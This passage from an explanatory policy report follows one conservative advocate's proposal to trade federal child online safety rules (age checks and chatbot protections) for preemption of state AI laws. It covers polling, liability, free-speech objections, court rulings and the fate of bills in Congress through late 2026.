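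The second set came from a Cygnal survey that Schweppe presented as one of APP's own. It found 81 percent support for age checks on adult websites and 83 percent for age checks in app stores, with the app store rule backed by 86 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats. In his essay, he reported these figures as support for the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act, but the questions named neither bill. They described a federal law meant to protect minors and did not mention the privacy drawbacks or the effect on adults.

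A separate survey in December 2025 did ask about the app store bill by name, and 79 percent of the 1,247 likely voters backed it, according to the Rainey Center's *Empowering Parents Voters Support App Store Accountability*. Researchers with less at stake have also found broad support for regulating AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 percent thought the government had done too little.

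Those results support Schweppe's claim that voters want rules, but they do not show that voters want states to lose their powers in exchange. Polls on preemption itself have found more opposition than support. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, conducted by YouGov in November 2025, found that 57 percent opposed letting Congress block state AI regulation through a military spending bill. Trump voters opposed the idea by 43 percent to 25, with the rest unsure. Earlier that year, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported similar opposition to the ten-year moratorium, including a 19-point margin against it among Republicans.

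| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnMessage for the Alliance for a Better Future | Likely voters, 5–9 March 2026; no sample size given | Safeguards for AI companies or no restrictions | 81% to 10% for safeguards |
| Cygnal for APP | 1,048 likely voters, 24–26 February 2026 | Federal age checks on adult websites | 81% in favor |
| Cygnal for APP | Same survey | Federal age checks in app stores | 83% in favor |
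| YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies | Voters, November 2025 | Blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill | 57% to 19% against |
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters, 2025 | Ten-year preemption of state AI rules in the budget bill | 59% against |

The sponsors of the last two polls also had a side in the dispute, and their wording favored it. "Block states from regulating artificial intelligence" sounds like a loss with no benefit, and mentioning a military spending bill gives respondents a reason to distrust the method. Neither question offered the federal child protections that Schweppe wanted in return, so a voter could have opposed the moratorium and still accepted his trade.

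The closest evidence on that point is another Common Sense Media finding, that 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Schweppe's proposal would give them federal rules but override some state ones. It may well be more popular than a moratorium without federal rules, but none of these polls compared it with a federal law that did not preempt state laws.

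### Liability

The framework's warning against "open-ended liability" is hard to reconcile with Schweppe's earlier work. In 2020 and again in 2023, he and Parshall wanted to narrow platforms' Section 230 immunity, and exposing technology companies to lawsuits was at the time one of the main ways he sought to change their behavior.

The positions can be reconciled. The child safety conditions in the 2020 plan depended on defined misconduct, such as knowingly permitting an adult's illicit contact with a child. A lawmaker could support liability for such misconduct and still oppose vague duties that could lead to a lawsuit over every bad outcome. But Schweppe did not draw this distinction in 2026, or say which lawsuits against AI companies he wanted Congress to preserve.

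The omission matters more for chatbots than it would for social media. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own system rather than from other users, so AI companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than Facebook does. If Congress interpreted the White House's advice broadly, it could give AI companies a protection that Schweppe had spent years trying to take away from social media companies.

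The OnMessage poll, which Schweppe cited in support of guardrails, also suggests that the framework's caution is unpopular. The Alliance for a Better Future reported that 88 percent of voters in the poll wanted companies held liable when inaccurate or dangerous information from their AI led to harm, and that 87 percent wanted companies and their leaders held liable if a court found their technology responsible for a child's suicide.

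Blackburn offered a version of the trade closer to his old position. Two days before the White House released its framework, she published a discussion draft that would repeal Section 230 and that differed from the framework on AI developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Schweppe admired her tactics. He thought she did not intend to pass the whole draft but was working to get parts of it into the final package, including the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill on platforms' duties to minors. He advised other advocates to bargain the same way, but he did not include liability in the terms he listed.

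### His position in June

By June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a package of this kind and consulting outside groups. APP was one of several conservative organizations at the meetings, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. Schweppe attended at least one. In Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026), he said that the administration wanted "to get a deal done" and that preemption had been its priority "since day one". He added that officials understood the importance of "a robust kid safety package".

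The scope of preemption was still undecided. A federal law might block state AI rules broadly, or it might displace state rules only on particular subjects, such as verifying the ages of social media users. The narrower version could directly affect APP's own cause, since a weak federal age rule might replace stronger state ones.

These remarks are Schweppe's last known public comments on AI policy as of December 2026. In them, he describes the administration's thinking more than his own, and he does not withdraw or add to the conditions he set in March.

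## Replies from other conservatives, and what became of the proposed trade

Conservatives disagreed about what Congress should offer in return for overriding state AI laws. Some wanted preemption with few conditions or none, while others demanded more than Schweppe did. Free-speech advocates objected to age verification, which he wanted in exchange for preemption. No known reply names him, since these writers were responding to the moratorium, the White House framework or the June negotiations, but their arguments apply to his position because he favored the same kind of trade.

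### Preemption with few conditions

Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, endorsed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025. He argued that regulation "must come from the federal government" because AI crosses state lines. The group, which published his statement, added that companies could not comply with fifty different state laws even if none was especially bad. Like Adam Thierer, the group cited the internet tax ban of the 1990s as a model.

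Schweppe accepted most of this reasoning but disagreed about what should replace the state laws. Norquist wanted regulation to come from Washington, yet the moratorium he backed contained no federal rules, and he asked for no child protections in return. The tax precedent is also a poor guide to child safety, because a ban on taxing internet access costs states revenue but doesn't remove a means of protecting children, as a ban on regulating chatbots would.

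Schweppe discussed only one member of this camp by name: Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. In his March essay, Schweppe wrote that he often disagreed with Chilson but greatly respected him as a fellow FTC alumnus, and credited Chilson with "an important point" about the White House framework.

Chilson and Schweppe read the framework in much the same way. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, compared it to a term sheet, the outline that parties to a business deal exchange before they write a contract. He rejected the charge that it took power from the states and gave nothing back, since six of its seven sections dealt with other matters, including children. But unlike Schweppe, he did not make his support depend on any particular child safety bill.

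Chilson also denied that preemption would give AI companies immunity. He argued that Section 230 limited lawsuits under existing legal theories, whereas the framework would stop states from creating new legal duties and leave general tort law alone. On this reading, a family could still sue an AI company for negligence. He wanted consistent rules across states because a model trained in one state is used in all of them, so the strictest state's rules could become the national standard.

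### The limits of "generally applicable" laws

Chilson's defense relies on states keeping their generally applicable laws. Critics of the framework point out that these do not include laws written specifically for AI chatbots.

The exemption for general laws preserves remedies for harm better than measures to prevent it. Suppose a state requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal teenagers to a crisis line. If Congress left states only their general laws, the state could no longer enforce that requirement. Its attorney general could still sue a chatbot company under the state's consumer protection statute after a child came to harm, but would have to persuade a court that an old ban on, say, deceptive practices covered the chatbot's conduct.

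Chilson wanted to stop AI-specific laws because he feared they would make developers pay for harm caused by third parties, and so shift enforcement from the wrongdoers to companies with money. That concern makes sense when a fraudster uses a general-purpose model to write scam emails, but much less sense for a companion chatbot, where the company's own product is talking to the child and no third party is involved. Congress could address his concern by preempting state duties on the developers of AI models while leaving states free to regulate chatbots offered to children.

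Schweppe's proposal deals with the objection only if the federal chatbot rule is at least as protective as the state rules it displaces, and his condition is worded too loosely to guarantee that.

### Conservatives who set a higher price

Mike Davis, the lawyer and activist who had opposed the moratorium, wanted any federal law to protect the "four Cs": children, conservatives, creators and communities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) also used the slogan to describe what a workable preemption law would contain. According to that post, the fight over the moratorium had produced a consensus that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without also creating a national framework.

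Schweppe shared that view, but his conditions covered only one of the four Cs. He set no terms on artists' control of their likenesses or on political censorship, though he had campaigned against censorship for years. The White House framework had sections on both subjects, so he may have thought he didn't need to bargain over them.

Other conservatives focused on how much state law Congress would displace. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) called preemption a bargain in which "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". (The Heritage Foundation founded The Daily Signal, which became independent in 2024.) The narrowest bargain it described was a federal floor, meaning minimum standards that states may exceed.

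Daniel Cochrane, a technology scholar at the Institute for Family Studies, proposed a similar test, but with a limit that Schweppe's conditions lack. In an interview for *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that preemption should reach only as far as the protections in the same bill, and that his institute would oppose a law that preempted "far more than what you protect". Under this test, Congress could replace state app store rules by enacting its own, but that would not justify overriding state chatbot laws.

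Blackburn's bill came closest to turning these demands into law. By mid-June, according to Mitchell's sources, the package she was negotiating with the White House contained the Senate version of KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Her office described the package's approach as "subject-matter" preemption, meaning states would lose authority only over the topics it covered.

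Blackburn asked for the Senate version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care that Schweppe had not made a condition. The duty would require platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling. But her package met only one of his three conditions, age checks in app stores. It lacked the SCREEN Act's age checks for pornography sites and a separate chatbot bill, and child safety groups were lobbying to add both.

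Meta also supported the app store bill. It had reportedly dropped its opposition to Blackburn's package, partly because of the preemption and partly because the bill could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. One advocate told Mitchell that they would probably not want a version of KOSA that Meta found acceptable. Meta's support means that one of Schweppe's main demands would benefit a company he had spent years trying to rein in, though it does not make app store checks a bad policy.

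### The free-speech case against age verification

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supported preemption, but not on the terms of the proposed trade. In *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, published in March 2026, Longe (2026) praised the framework as Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI. Three months later, in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, his colleague Loesel (2026) urged the administration to abandon the talks with Blackburn.

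Loesel argued that the package would trade free expression for free markets. Under KOSA, platforms would owe minors "reasonable care" to prevent harms such as anxiety and eating disorders. Because that standard is subjective, he expected platforms to hide or restrict lawful speech to avoid liability. The App Store Accountability Act would apply the same age checks to gambling, Bible and weather apps, so every adult would have to prove their age to reach harmless material. He also criticized the GUARD Act for making adults identify themselves before using a companion chatbot.

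He thought Congress should consider the child safety bills separately if they could stand on their merits. Schweppe had at first argued for his two age verification bills that way, so the two men disagreed more about the bills than about the bargaining.

Loesel proposed relying instead on the parental controls that Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI already offer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, made the same argument to the Senate in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Voluntary controls help only the children whose parents find them and turn them on. That is a good reason to require companies to turn on protective settings for minors by default, but a weaker reason to check every adult's age.

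### What the courts have allowed

Supporters of age verification answer the constitutional objection by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. It reasoned that adults have no right to avoid age checks for material that the state may lawfully keep from children.

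How far that ruling protects the SCREEN Act depends on the version. Mitchell reported that the House text applied only to sites where at least 30 percent of the content was pornographic, close to the Texas threshold. Child safety groups considered it watered down. The Senate bill had no such threshold when EFF (2026), a digital rights group, campaigned against it, so it could reach a general-purpose site with a small amount of explicit material. That version would protect children in more places but also put age checks in front of much more speech that is lawful for everyone. The Supreme Court did not consider age checks that broad in *Paxton*.

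The ruling offers less support for the App Store Accountability Act, because most apps contain nothing that a state could forbid children to see. In December 2025 a federal judge in Austin temporarily blocked the Texas app store law. He applied strict scrutiny and likened the law to requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door. That reasoning conflicts with Schweppe's suggestion that courts might treat app store rules as a matter of contract law and parental rights, but a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not settle the question.

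Other rulings on children's online safety have been mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) noted that many state laws on children's online safety had failed First Amendment challenges. A federal law would face the same challenges. If Congress preempted the state laws and a court then struck down the federal protections, the states might be unable to replace them unless the federal statute provided for that outcome.

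### The June offer

White House officials briefed child safety groups, including APP, in the second week of June. They came from the National Economic Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the chief of staff's office and the first lady's office. Mitchell's sources said the officials presented five points: one on KOSA, two on preempting state AI laws, and two on app stores and app developers.

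The points on preemption went well beyond Blackburn's subject-matter approach. They covered state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, but also all state social media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official told Mitchell that the meeting was preliminary and that the administration had no position on the proposals.

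By Schweppe's conditions, this was a poor offer. It included age checks in app stores, but none of its five points dealt with pornography sites or created a federal chatbot rule. It would still have overridden state chatbot laws. Anyone who accepted it unchanged would have traded existing protections against AI for rules mostly about social media and app stores.

### Two approaches in the House

On 29 June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. The Act combined 14 bills (McKinnon, 2026, *'The House Is on Fire'*) and included the SCREEN Act's age checks, so it met the first of Schweppe's conditions.

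The kids safety package passed by the House did not preempt state AI laws. According to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, its final version came from a compromise between the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. An earlier version had cleared the committee on a party-line vote in March. The new one set minimum federal standards and let states adopt stricter ones. The House had therefore approved child protections without the administration getting preemption in return. For Schweppe, this was arguably better than a trade, since children would gain federal protections and states would keep their own.

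The concession was a weaker KOSA. The House version left out the duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The same day, Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, rejected it as "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

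In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, which dealt with preemption but not with children. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and that industry, civil society and labor groups all had objections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

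Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict an advanced model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning that kind of risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). They would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

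The FRONTIER Act meets none of Schweppe's conditions, but it would also preempt little state law that matters to his cause. It comes close to meeting Cochrane's test, because it would preempt state rules only on the subject that Congress was regulating. It also undercuts the trade's assumption that Congress would have to offer child safety measures to get preemption, since Obernolte and Trahan offered rules on catastrophic risk instead.

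### The Senate and the midterms

The Senate acted first on chatbots, when its Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act in late April. The Miami Herald noted that Cruz voted for it days after introducing his own, milder CHATBOT Act.

On 5 August Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes duties beyond family accounts and parental consent. AI companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and alert the parents of those with family accounts. These provisions easily satisfy Schweppe's chatbot condition.

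The committee also approved KOSA and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Privacy Act would let a chatbot keep what it learned from a child's conversations for only 30 days unless a parent agreed to longer.

The SCREEN Act did worse. It won a party-line vote of 15 to 13, but too few senators attended in person for the result to count under Senate rules, so the committee has to vote again. No later vote is known. One of Mitchell's sources had predicted in June that adding the SCREEN Act to a package would attract votes because Democrats would not want to oppose something so popular, but every Democrat who voted in August opposed it. Age checks in general polled strongly, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she could not support the bill as written.

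| Bill | Which of Schweppe's conditions it would meet | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Age checks on adult websites | Passed the House, 29 June |
| SCREEN Act (Senate) | Age checks on adult websites | Won a committee vote on 5 August but needs another |
| App Store Accountability Act | Age checks in app stores | House committee approval by March |
| CHATBOT Act | Chatbot protections | Senate committee approval, 5 August |
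| GUARD Act | Chatbot protections | Senate committee approval, April |
| KOSA (Senate) | None | Senate committee approval, 5 August |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Introduced in the House, 23 July |

After the August votes, Cruz planned to seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). The duty of care remained the main obstacle for KOSA. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, KOSA was unlikely to pass before the midterm elections but might advance in the session between November and January. The Senate has held no known floor vote on it since.

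In September the Senate turned to catastrophic risk. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional sources saw only one AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Schweppe had asked for neither of those federal powers. There is no sign that Congress has enacted the draft.

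Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Any bill that has not passed by January will lapse. CT Mirror recounts that this happened to KOSA, which the Senate approved by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but the House did not take up. Its sponsors had to start again. The CHATBOT Act has Democratic sponsors and could return in much the same form. The SCREEN Act would need Democratic votes that it did not get in August.
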